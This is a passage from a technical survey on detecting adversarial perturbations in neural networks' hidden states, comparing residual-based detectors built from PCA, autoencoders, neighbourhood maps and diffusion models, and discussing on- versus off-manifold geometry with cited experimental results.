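| (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Distance from the plane detects only the last state. The line gives a clean state a score of 0.64 and the centre a score of 0, although the centre should score higher. Dividing by the variance doesn't help, because the centre is the mean of the clean states, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0, lower than that of any clean state.

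### The nearest point and its approximation

Ideally, a detector would project each state x onto the nearest point of the curved manifold M. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, write this embedding function as

E(x) = argmin_{z ∈ M} ½‖x − z‖².

The residual is x − E(x), as before. For a state in the plane of the circle, E(x) = x/‖x‖, so (3, 4, 0) goes to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and scores 16. At the centre, the nearest point is not unique, but the distance to the circle is still 1.

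Nobody has a formula for the manifold of a real layer's hidden states, so the builder has to learn one from examples, usually with an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder g, compresses the d numbers of a hidden state into r numbers, called the code. This narrow middle is the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder h, expands the code back into d numbers. The builder trains both halves on clean states alone to minimize the reconstruction loss

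(1/N) Σ ‖x_i − h(g(x_i))‖².

The embedding function is then E(x) = h(g(x)), and the detection score is ‖x − h(g(x))‖². If g and h are both linear, the best autoencoder finds the principal subspace, so any advantage over PCA has to come from the nonlinear layers.

The autoencoder only approximates the nearest-point projection. The training loss uses only clean states and doesn't require the network to map a perturbed state to the nearest point on the manifold. The output for a perturbed state depends on how the trained network behaves away from its training data.

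The width of the bottleneck is another difficulty. A continuous encoder that gives each state a single number will give the same number to at least one pair of opposite points on the circle, because the difference between the codes at θ and θ + 180° changes sign over half a turn and so is zero somewhere. The decoder returns the same output for both points. Since they are 2 apart, at least one has a squared error of 1 or more, which is at least as large as the error the centre should get. With two numbers in the bottleneck, the autoencoder can reconstruct the whole circle, but it can also learn to copy the entire plane, in which case the centre's error is again zero.

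### Adding the classifier's loss

Chen and colleagues train the embedding function at layer t on a sum of two losses:

(1/N) Σ [ CE(x_{i,T}, y_i) + ‖E_t(x_{i,t}) − x_{i,t}‖² ].

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which is small when the network gives the correct label y_i a high probability. The second term is the reconstruction loss. Here x_{i,T} is the network's output when the reconstructed states replace the original ones.

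The reconstruction loss weights errors in every direction equally, but the label may depend on only a few. In the ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, nine components out of 512 held nearly all the information about the class. An autoencoder that reproduced the other 503 well but blurred those nine slightly could change many labels despite a low reconstruction loss. The cross-entropy term penalizes such errors. It requires labels for the clean inputs but no examples of attacks.

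Chen and colleagues use these embedding functions to correct hidden states, where the only goal is to keep the right label. The benefit for a detector is less clear, because Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signs of an attack mainly in directions that the classifier hardly uses, and the extra term does not improve the fit there.

### An autoencoder at each hidden layer

In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) built a detector from several autoencoders, each trained on hidden states from clean inputs at a different depth. They tested it on two image classifiers, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet. They placed an autoencoder at the end of each group of layers to compress the hidden state there to 64 numbers.

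Wójcik and colleagues use Wasserstein autoencoders, whose training also pushes the codes of clean states towards a Gaussian distribution. The length of a code therefore indicates how unusual a state's position along the manifold is. They take two features from each autoencoder, the reconstruction error and the length of the code. The code length can reveal a large shift along the manifold, which the reconstruction error misses.

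They combine the features in two ways. In the supervised setting, they train a support vector machine on clean and adversarial images, using the full codes instead of the two summary features. A tenth of the test set is used for training and the rest for evaluation. In the unsupervised setting, they train an Isolation Forest on clean data only. It splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to isolate. In both settings, images with random noise count as normal, so the detector has to distinguish attacks from harmless noise.

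The table gives areas under the ROC curve for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. The second row gives results for the method of Lee and colleagues, which also trains on attacks.

| Detector | FGSM | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, full codes | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.864 | 0.950 | 0.974 |
| Supervised, Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 | 0.898 |
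| Clean data only, error and code length | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.782 | 0.743 | 0.773 |
| Clean data only, error | 0.974 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.698 |
| Clean data only, code length | 0.709 | 0.903 | 0.462 | 0.498 | 0.753 |

Much of the supervised performance depends on having seen the attack. Without attack examples, the area for Carlini-Wagner falls from 0.950 to 0.743. Training on FGSM images alone raises it to 0.882, but gives lower areas for the basic iterative method (0.915) and DeepFool (0.708) than training on clean data alone. Under the same conditions, the Mahalanobis method did better on all three attacks, reaching 0.939 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.989 for the basic iterative method and 0.781 for DeepFool. On the DenseNet, the autoencoders did better than the Mahalanobis method on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

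Wójcik and colleagues expected adversarial perturbations to move a hidden state mainly off the manifold. As they increased the perturbation size, the reconstruction error usually grew more than the code length. Jha, Jang and colleagues had reported something similar for input images in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, where the distance of adversarial images from the clean data grew with the confidence of the attack.

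The detection figures support this for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, where the code length is no better than guessing and adding it to the reconstruction error makes detection worse. The PGD figures are evidence against it. On the ResNet, the code length detects PGD better than the reconstruction error does. The difference is large on CIFAR-100, 0.767 against 0.580, so a detector using only the reconstruction error would be close to useless there.

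### Which layers work best

Wójcik and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate clean from adversarial states, and recorded how much it relied on each layer's features. The deepest layers were the most useful for every attack except FGSM, whose images stood out early in the network. The states of DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD images stayed among the clean ones for several layers and moved away only near the end.

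They suggest that the layers amplify the perturbation. If each of 34 layers stretched a small change by a factor of 1.2, the change would grow by a factor of about 490. But stretching would also spread the clean states apart, and detection improves only if the perturbation grows faster than ordinary variation. Katzir and Elovici start from a simpler reason to expect a difference near the output, which is that a successful attack has to change the class by the last layer.

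Running the encoders, which have three convolutional layers each, adds less time than running the classifier once. A rival method that also needs no attack examples checks how the output changes under random noise, which requires running the classifier 256 times per image. It reached 0.962 for PGD on the same ResNet but only 0.463 for FGSM.

### Maps that preserve neighbourhoods

Some nonlinear methods have no decoder. t-SNE, a technique mostly used to draw pictures of high-dimensional data, places points on a map of two or three dimensions so that points close together in the original space stay close together on the map. Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, use such maps in a detector with several stages:

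1. At each monitored layer, they fit one t-SNE map for every class.
2. On each map, they estimate the density of the clean points by placing a small smooth bump on every point and adding the bumps up.
3. For a new input, they look up the density at its position on every map. This gives one score per class at each layer.
4. A final detector takes the scores from all layers and decides whether the input is adversarial.

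For a clean handwritten digit, the score of the true class was above 0.5 at layer after layer. For an adversarial version of the digit, that score fell almost to zero and became hard to distinguish from the scores of the other classes.

A detector has to place new inputs on an existing map, which standard t-SNE cannot do. It moves a fixed set of points until their neighbourhoods match those in the original space, and it outputs coordinates only for those points. Rerunning it with a new point would be slow and could rearrange the whole map. Crecchi and colleagues cite a parametric version of t-SNE, which trains a neural network to turn hidden states into map coordinates. The trained network can then place new states directly.

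The maps also require examples of attacks. On MNIST, a map learned from clean states alone did not separate clean from adversarial images, while one learned from both separated them clearly. Crecchi and colleagues therefore generate adversarial images with the Carlini-Wagner attack before fitting the maps, then estimate density from the clean points alone. Clean data may not be enough because the maps have no decoder. Without a reconstruction there is no residual, and two states at very different distances from the manifold can map to the same point.

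The small convolutional classifiers used to test the detector had accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10. FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD reduced both accuracies to nearly zero. With the detector, accuracy stayed above 80% on MNIST and above 70% on CIFAR-10, averaged over perturbations of increasing size. In these figures, "adversarial" is an extra class, so an input counts as correct if the system either labels it correctly or rightly flags it as adversarial. True and false positive rates can't be calculated from them.

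In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks through Neural Activations*, Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021) used UMAP to map each layer's activations to two dimensions, without using any attack examples. They then computed the centre of every class on each map. Their score is the weighted share of layers at which the class centre nearest to the new input matches the network's prediction. On a subset of ImageNet, the area under the curve was 0.74 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.66 for FGSM. FGSM is usually the easiest attack to detect, so two dimensions seem to discard too much information. Annett and colleagues expect more dimensions to help but did not test this.

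### When the autoencoder reconstructs too much

A detector based on reconstruction error works only if the autoencoder reconstructs perturbed states badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* shows that nonlinear autoencoders, like PCA, can reconstruct anomalies well. Most autoencoders use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough outside the clean data, moving further out may no longer switch any unit on or off, in which case the network behaves like a linear map. If the clean states lie on a stretch of the diagonal (1, 1), an autoencoder that reconstructs them perfectly can also perfectly reconstruct the distant point (1000, 1000).

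The paper's experiments on MNIST found such points. One autoencoder, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, had a bottleneck of two numbers, so a simple search could cover the possible codes. Decoding the code (−4.2, −5.2) gave an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

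Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly prevent the first kind of failure but not the second. A code-length feature like the one Wójcik and colleagues use has the same limits. It should flag a code far outside the normal range, but it may miss a blend of two digits, because the blend's code lies between ordinary ones.

These images came from a search over codes, not from small perturbations of clean images, and they involve pixels rather than hidden states. They prove that blind spots exist but don't show that an attack would reach one by accident. The failures depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some appeared in one round of training and disappeared by the next. Good results on a test set are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has no blind spots. The paper recommends using PGD to search the codes for outputs that have low reconstruction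 error but look nothing like clean data.

### Projecting twice

Projecting onto a principal subspace a second time changes nothing, because P(Px) = Px. The exact nearest-point projection onto a manifold has the same property, since a point already on the manifold is its own nearest point. An autoencoder may lack this property. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of nonlinear embedding functions, although strictly the learned approximation causes the problem.

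Suppose an autoencoder moves each state only 80% of the way to the unit circle. A state at radius 2 goes to radius 1.2, and a second pass takes it to 1.04. The first residual has a squared length of 0.64, though the squared distance to the circle is 1. The reconstructed state at radius 1.2 would have a residual of zero if it were on the manifold, but its squared residual is about 0.026.

This is often harmless for detection. If every score shrinks by the same proportion, so does the threshold, because the builder sets it with the same autoencoder. But if the proportion varies between regions, a state can score higher than another that is further from the manifold. The effect on correction is more direct, because the corrected state is still off the manifold.

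### The cost of a poor manifold

If the learned manifold doesn't match the clean states, projection can move a state towards the wrong class. Chen and colleagues measured this by correcting the same networks with different embedding functions. For the input image, the better version uses a fully convolutional network, and the worse one uses SegNet, a network designed for dividing images into regions. They also tried principal subspaces fitted with PCA. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer ResNet with ordinary training. The AutoAttack perturbations come from an oblivious attacker.

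| Embedding function | Clean images | AutoAttack, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L2 | AutoAttack, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SegNet | 82.97% | 40.29% | 53.61% | 50.69% |
| PCA | 87.04% | 59.98% | 73.01% | 73.04% |
| fully convolutional network | 92.81% | 63.89% | 82.1% | 75.75% |

Replacing the better embedding function with the worse one lowered performance by about 10 percentage points on clean images and 24 under L-infinity attacks. The drops were similar for networks with 34 and 50 layers. The flat subspace did better than the worse learned manifold in every column.

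Even a good learned manifold is not always worth the effort. Across five networks with ordinary training, it improved on PCA by 2 to 14 points under L-infinity attacks. But for a ResNet-18 that had already been adversarially trained, PCA did better under L1 attacks, with 50.41% compared to 42.85% for the learned manifold. SegNet is not a bad choice in general, since Chen and colleagues used it for their main experiments on Tiny-ImageNet.

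The figures measure correction, so they don't translate directly into detection rates. But an autoencoder that reconstructs clean states badly gives those states high scores, so the builder has to raise the threshold, and the detector misses more attacks.

### Diffusion models of hidden states

More recent work often replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from data. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average the feature maps from five depths of an image network and join the results into a vector z_0 of 720 numbers. They then add noise,

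z_t = √ᾱ_t z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t shrinks as the step t increases. The diffusion model, trained only on familiar images, removes the noise again, and the score measures how far the result differs from z_0.

The noise serves the same purpose as the bottleneck, because it destroys details that the model has to fill in using patterns learned from familiar data. Between about 3 and 10 steps of noise, out of a possible 100, worked best. The model reconstructed everything well after one step and nothing well after many.

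With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average area under the curve was 0.997, compared with 0.812 for an autoencoder on the same features. With photographs of celebrity faces, the areas were 0.9998 and 0.417, respectively. An area below 0.5 means the autoencoder tended to reconstruct unfamiliar images better than familiar ones, so the failure seen in the MNIST experiments also occurs in the features of a real network. None of the test images were adversarial.

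A diffusion model can fail in the same way. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that it may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or better. They add a second score based on how sensitive the model's internal features are, and report an average area about 6 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier methods. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a diffusion model without relying on reconstruction. It estimates how the density of the data curves around a state and checks whether the result is typical of familiar data. Simple autoencoders are also still used. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains one on safe inputs only.

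The largest model of this kind so far comes from research on controlling language models. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion hidden states from Llama language models. They wanted to repair hidden states after steering, which adds a vector to a state to change the language model's behaviour. Strong steering pushes the state off the manifold and makes the text less fluent. To repair the state, they mixed it with an equal share of noise and then removed the noise in 20 steps. This moved the state back towards the manifold and made the text more fluent at the same steering strength.

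Their model also changes ordinary states very little. Replacing the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with the model's reconstructions raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for analysing such states. This would help a detector, since clean inputs should score low, but Luo and colleagues mention flagging unusual states only as future work. Because the noise is random, two passes over the same state give different results, so a detector would probably have to average several passes.

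*CLIPure* (2025) tests a generative model against adversarial perturbations, but uses it to correct them rather than detect them. It works on the representations of CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. On ImageNet, the version with a diffusion model reached 73.1% clean accuracy and 65.0% robust accuracy. A simpler version, which replaces the diffusion model with cosine similarity, reached 76.3% clean and 72.6% robust accuracy.

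## Which perturbation directions the residual registers

Let x be the clean hidden state at some layer and z the change an attack on the input causes there. The detector then scores x + z, and the rise in the score depends on the length of z and its direction relative to the target manifold.

### Splitting a perturbation

For a principal subspace with projection P, and Q = I − P, any change z is the sum of an in-manifold part Pz and an off-manifold part Qz. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths, or energies, add up:

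‖z‖² = ‖Pz‖² + ‖Qz‖².

The score of the perturbed state is

s(x + z) = ‖Q(x − μ) + Qz‖².

If the clean state lies exactly on the subspace, Q(x − μ) is zero and the score is ‖Qz‖². The in-manifold part of z does not affect the score, as in the three-coordinate example.

Real clean states lie slightly off the subspace. With e = Q(x − μ) for the clean residual, the perturbation changes the score by

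2 e·Qz + ‖Qz‖².

The first term can be negative. For example, if e has length 0.1, a step of 0.1 straight back towards the subspace lowers the score to zero. An oblivious attacker has no reason to choose that direction, and when many dimensions are discarded, an arbitrary direction is nearly perpendicular to e, so the first term is usually small.

The directions at right angles to the manifold make up its normal space. If a perturbation z makes an angle φ with the normal space, its off-manifold energy is ‖z‖² cos² φ, which is 97% of the total at 10 degrees and half at 45 degrees. Because this energy also depends on length, a perturbation perpendicular to the manifold can still be too short to reach the threshold.

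On a curved manifold the same split works at each point, with the tangent plane in place of the subspace, but only for small steps. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends about 0.005 outside the circle and scores 0.000025. A step of 0.1 straight outwards scores 0.01, or 400 times as much.

### How much of a random perturbation is in-manifold

Suppose z points in a random direction, with no direction more likely than any other. Rotate the axes so that the first r of them run along the subspace. By symmetry, each of the d coordinates has the same expected share of the energy. The shares sum to 1, so each is 1/d, and the expected in-manifold share is

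r/d.

The average share is 1.8% for r = 9 and d = 512, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet test. For r = 100 and d = 4,096 it is 2.4%, and the share for a single random perturbation rarely differs from that average by more than one percentage point.

A random perturbation is therefore almost entirely off-manifold whenever r is much smaller than d, which makes it the baseline for judging adversarial perturbations. If 97% of an adversarial perturbation's energy is off-manifold, the residual will register it, but the residual will also register random noise of the same length, so the figure alone is not evidence that attacks are biased toward off-manifold directions.

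### Measurements on circles and natural images

The codimension of a manifold is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the manifold's own dimension, here d − r. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension makes networks vulnerable because training teaches a network to label points on the manifold, but an attacker can move points anywhere in the space around it. Each extra dimension gives the attacker more directions for moving them off the manifold.

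They tested this on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, one for each class. Both circles lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, and adding coordinates that are always zero raises the codimension without changing the data. They trained networks to tell the circles apart, attacked the networks with FGSM steps of length 1, and measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space. The table gives the share of perturbations within 10 degrees of the normal space. For comparison, the last column gives the share expected for random directions, calculated from geometry.

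| Codimension | FGSM perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the attack's perturbations point away from the circle far more directly than random directions would. The difference almost disappears at 100, and at 500 about 7% of the perturbations have a larger in-manifold part than almost any random direction would. The perturbations are still mostly off-manifold at all four codimensions.

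Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, made similar measurements on photographs and handwritten digits. Nobody knows the true manifold of such images, so they approximated it near each test image with an autoencoder. They changed each number in the image's code slightly, decoded the result, and used the flat space spanned by the resulting changes in the image as the local manifold. They trained the autoencoder on only two classes per dataset for CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) and ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks).

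They then attacked each image with an L2 version of PGD and computed the ratio of the whole perturbation's length to that of its in-manifold part. For a random perturbation, this ratio is about √(d/r). They also measured how much of the change in the classifier's output came from the in-manifold part alone. In a second experiment, they forced the attack to stay on the local manifold, or off it, and recorded how large a perturbation it needed.

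| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the image (d) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the manifold (r) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length ratio, random perturbation | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length ratio, PGD | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Share of the effect from the in-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an on-manifold attack, as a multiple of a free one | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
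| Length of an off-manifold attack, as a multiple of a free one | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Squaring and inverting the PGD ratios gives in-manifold energies of about 7%, 3% and 3%, so the residual should register nearly all of a PGD perturbation. But the ratio is higher than for a random vector only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the in-manifold energy is more than three times that of a random vector. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because a linear model can already classify MNIST well.

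The other rows of the table add less independent evidence than they seem to, because all the rows reflect the fact that the gradient points mostly off the manifold. Close to an image, a classifier is roughly linear, and an L2 attack moves along its gradient. If the classifier were exactly linear, the in-manifold part of the attack would account for the same share of its effect as of its energy (squared length). To have the same effect, an attack confined to the manifold would have to be longer by the ratio of the full gradient's length to the length of its in-manifold part. The measured values are close to both predictions.

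Shamir and colleagues attribute this to how networks learn. They propose that training first moves the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary would then be perpendicular to the manifold. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, would deepen the dimples and give the gradient a larger component along the manifold. If they are right, a residual detector should work less well on an adversarially trained network.

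*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a way to compute a linear subspace of adversarial perturbations directly from a network's trained parameters, without running an attack. The method works only for small perturbations. Training against this subspace required 8.7 times less computation than 40-step adversarial training.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

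Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold is known. The dataset, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and typeface, these transformations are the only way to move along the manifold. When they attacked an image with PGD and searched for the nearest point on the manifold, they almost always recovered the original image, which means the perturbation was nearly orthogonal to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by the span of an image's 50 nearest neighbours. Random noise would also have been nearly orthogonal to the EMNIST approximation, since only 50/784, or 6.4%, of its energy would lie in that span.

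Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. An image qualifies if the network mislabels it although its original label is still the most probable one. The second condition excludes cases like a 5 that has turned into a 6. To find such images, they trained an encoder and decoder for each class, and searched for a small change to an image's code that made the classifier mislabel the decoded image. The search was much harder than an ordinary attack, but it succeeded. The resulting changes were ones a writer or designer might make, such as bolder strokes or an 8 without its tail, rather than noise.

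More training data lowered the success rate of on-manifold attacks along with the test error, but had little effect on ordinary attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, meaning realistic inputs that the network has not learned to label correctly. A perfect residual detector would accept all of them, because it measures only distance from the manifold, and that distance is zero for these inputs.

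Such errors can exist even in a network that appears to make none. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then used PGD to search for errors on the inner sphere, projecting the point back onto the sphere after every step. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

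Gilmer and colleagues also prove that this holds for any network with an appreciable error rate. If a classifier mislabels a fraction q of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For q = 1% and d = 500, this is 0.10.

The residual would miss all of these errors. But the sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so it is a poor model of the low-dimensional surfaces that a detector relies on. With 20 dimensions instead of 500, the same formula gives about 0.5, and in the experiments the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the theorem as a warning about geometry and says that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

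### From inputs to hidden states

All these experiments measured perturbations of inputs, whereas the detector measures hidden states. Applying their results to hidden states requires a justification beyond geometry alone.

To first order, the layers up to layer t multiply a small input change by a matrix J, the Jacobian. A step along the image manifold leads to another clean image, so J maps it to a step along the surface of clean hidden states. An off-manifold step may become partly in-manifold in the hidden layer, because J does not generally preserve right angles. For example, suppose the input space is two-dimensional, the manifold lies along the first axis, and J sends (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0.1). The perturbation (0, 1) is entirely off-manifold at the input, but it becomes (1, 0.1) in the hidden layer, where 99% of its energy is in-manifold. A different J could instead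 stretch the off-manifold part.

Near the output there is a reason to expect a substantial in-manifold part. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum w·x, so a perturbation changes it by

w·z = w·Pz + w·Qz.

If the weights w lie almost entirely within the principal subspace, the off-manifold part of a perturbation can barely change the label, so the in-manifold part must cause most of the change. Shamir and colleagues found the reverse for images. Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet, in which nine components carried nearly all the class information, may have such weights. But they tested clean states, which hardly vary along the other components, so a large deviation along those components might still affect the label if the weights there are not small.

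The case for using the residual in hidden layers therefore rests on measurements there. Li and Li, and later Kamoi and Kobayashi, found that adversarial states spread unusually widely along low-variance components. Li and Li also found a change within the manifold, where adversarial states shrank towards the centre along the leading components. The raw class scores fell too. Clean images averaged about one class with a score above 20, while adversarial images averaged 0.01. The network's predictions still appeared confident because the scores of the competing classes fell even further. The residual registers only the spread along the discarded components, so it misses this shrinkage.

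*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, to the layers of an 18-layer ResNet. Adversarial images activated more features than clean ones. For FGSM, the ratio was about 1.3 in the early layers and 1.02 in the last group of layers. For PGD, the increase was modest at first, but the ratio reached 2.8 in the last group. The autoencoders of Wójcik and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with FGSM standing out in early layers and PGD in late ones. The 2025 result supports the residual only indirectly, because it counts active features instead of measuring distance from a manifold. *Semantic Router* (2025) also gives only indirect support. It reports that perturbed images lie far from clean ones in the second-to-last layer of the vision-language model LLaVA, but that distance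 may run along the clean manifold or away from it.

The main contrary evidence comes from *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* by Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022). They used four attacks on two small MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. Each attack kept a different measure of the perturbation's size small: the number of changed pixels, the L1 norm, the L2 norm (Carlini-Wagner) or the L-infinity norm (PGD). At each layer, they found an adversarial state's nearest neighbours among the training states of the correct class and the wrongly predicted class, and counted how many belonged to the correct class.

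PGD states usually ended up with neighbours almost entirely from the wrong class. States from the L1 and L2 attacks often had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer, although the network mislabelled them. A second method, which measured distances to the convex hull of the nearest neighbours in each class, also showed PGD moving states the most.

A state can be close to the correct class and still be off the manifold. If it moves at a right angle to the correct class's surface, it keeps its old neighbours however far it moves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell saw this on their circles, where a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point was almost perfectly accurate on the adversarial examples. The neighbour counts of Pócoš and colleagues are therefore compatible with a large residual.

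On two-dimensional UMAP plots, the adversarial states lay among those of ordinary test images at most layers. For the MNIST networks, a numerical measure of how much two sets of points mix gave the same result. Noise images that the networks confidently assigned to a class stood apart at every layer. UMAP and the mixing measure both depend mainly on overall distances between states, so they could miss a small shift along directions in which clean states hardly vary. The residual could miss it too if it isn't divided by the variance.

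Perturbation size may explain part of the difference between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the PGD perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for Carlini-Wagner. If the layers had the same effect on both kinds, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations would produce a score about fifty times lower. This fits the repeated finding that attacks designed to make the smallest possible change are the hardest to detect.

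### Combining the two directions

A network that withstands in-manifold and off-manifold perturbations separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, prove this with four measures of risk, each of them a share of the data points:

- the standard risk is the share that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation;
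- the in-manifold risk is the share with a mislabelled point nearby on the manifold;
- the normal risk is the share with a mislabelled point within ε at a right angle to the manifold;
- the adversarial risk is the share with a mislabelled point within ε in any direction.

In their example, the data lie on a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and all have the same label. The classifier labels the whole segment correctly, so the standard and in-manifold risks are zero. Above and below most of the segment, it also labels points correctly to a distance far beyond ε, but at n narrow places, each 1/n² wide, it does so only to a distance of ε/2. A perturbation at a right angle to the segment succeeds only from these places, which have a total width of 1/n, so the normal risk is 1/n. But if the places are close enough together, a diagonal perturbation of length ε can reach the mislabelled region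 above one of them from anywhere on the segment. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the normal risk is 1% and the adversarial risk is 100%.

The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper states that the adversarial risk can be nonzero when the normal and in-manifold risks are both zero. The proof is slightly weaker, because the normal risk approaches zero as n grows but never reaches it. If it were exactly zero, another theorem in the paper would bound the adversarial risk, for small enough ε, by the standard risk plus the in-manifold risk within 2ε. The extra risk comes from points that are safe themselves but have an unsafe neighbour, and the paper's general bound includes a separate term for it.

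The theorem applies to any space and any continuous classifier, so the points could be hidden states and the classifier could be the remaining layers. In the example, every successful attack has to rise at least ε/2 above the segment, so a residual detector would give it a nonzero score. But up to three quarters of the perturbation's energy can be in-manifold, and at that limit the score is only a quarter of what a purely off-manifold step of the same length would receive. Testing a detector only on purely off-manifold perturbations would therefore overstate its performance.

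### One manifold for all classes or one for each

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model data as lying on a separate manifold for each class. A single principal subspace fitted to all classes also contains the empty space between these manifolds, so a state can move from one class to another without raising its score.

Suppose a layer has three units. Clean cat states lie at (3, a, 0) and clean dog states at (−3, a, 0), where a ranges from −1 to 1. The remaining layers label a state "dog" if its first coordinate is below 1. The 99% rule gives r = 2, and the principal subspace is the plane where the third coordinate is zero. Fitting each class separately gives two parallel lines. The table gives squared distances.

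| State | Label | Shared plane | Nearest class's line | Predicted class's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), clean cat | cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 1), pushed off the plane | cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0), pushed just over the boundary | dog | 0 | 6.25 | 12.25 |
| (−3, 0, 0), pushed all the way | dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class lines reveal the state that stops just beyond the boundary, where an attack seeking the smallest change would tend to leave it. This fits the drop in DeepFool detection on CIFAR-100 when Kamoi and Kobayashi left out the class means. The last state in the table is identical to a clean dog's state at this layer, so no distance from clean states can reveal it. A detector would have to catch it earlier in the network.

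The third row also shows an advantage of measuring from the predicted class instead of the nearest one. The state is closer to the cats, but the network classifies it as a dog, so its distance from the predicted class is larger. Pócoš and colleagues observed this mismatch in many L1 and L2 attacks. However, measuring from the predicted class causes more false alarms on clean images that the network mislabels, since they may also lie far from that class.

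One could also subtract the shared distance from the class distance, as in the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Janiak and colleagues describe for detecting unfamiliar images. In directions where the class means coincide, the two distances have nearly the same terms, so the subtraction cancels them and the score depends mainly on the directions that separate the classes. This could work poorly for adversarial perturbations, because it would discard much of the evidence in the low-variance directions.

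Class-specific manifolds also need more data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for a layer with 512 units. Lee and colleagues ease this problem by sharing one covariance matrix across classes. In early layers, where the classes still overlap, separate manifolds are unlikely to be worth the effort.

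## When a low-dimensional target manifold makes detection effective

Chen and colleagues (2021) claim that embedding functions detect perturbations if most of the perturbation is off-manifold and the target manifold has few dimensions. The first condition depends on the attack and the layer, and the evidence for it in hidden layers is mixed. The second depends partly on the builder's choice of r and partly on how closely a surface with so few dimensions can fit the clean states.

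### The error theorem for linear layers

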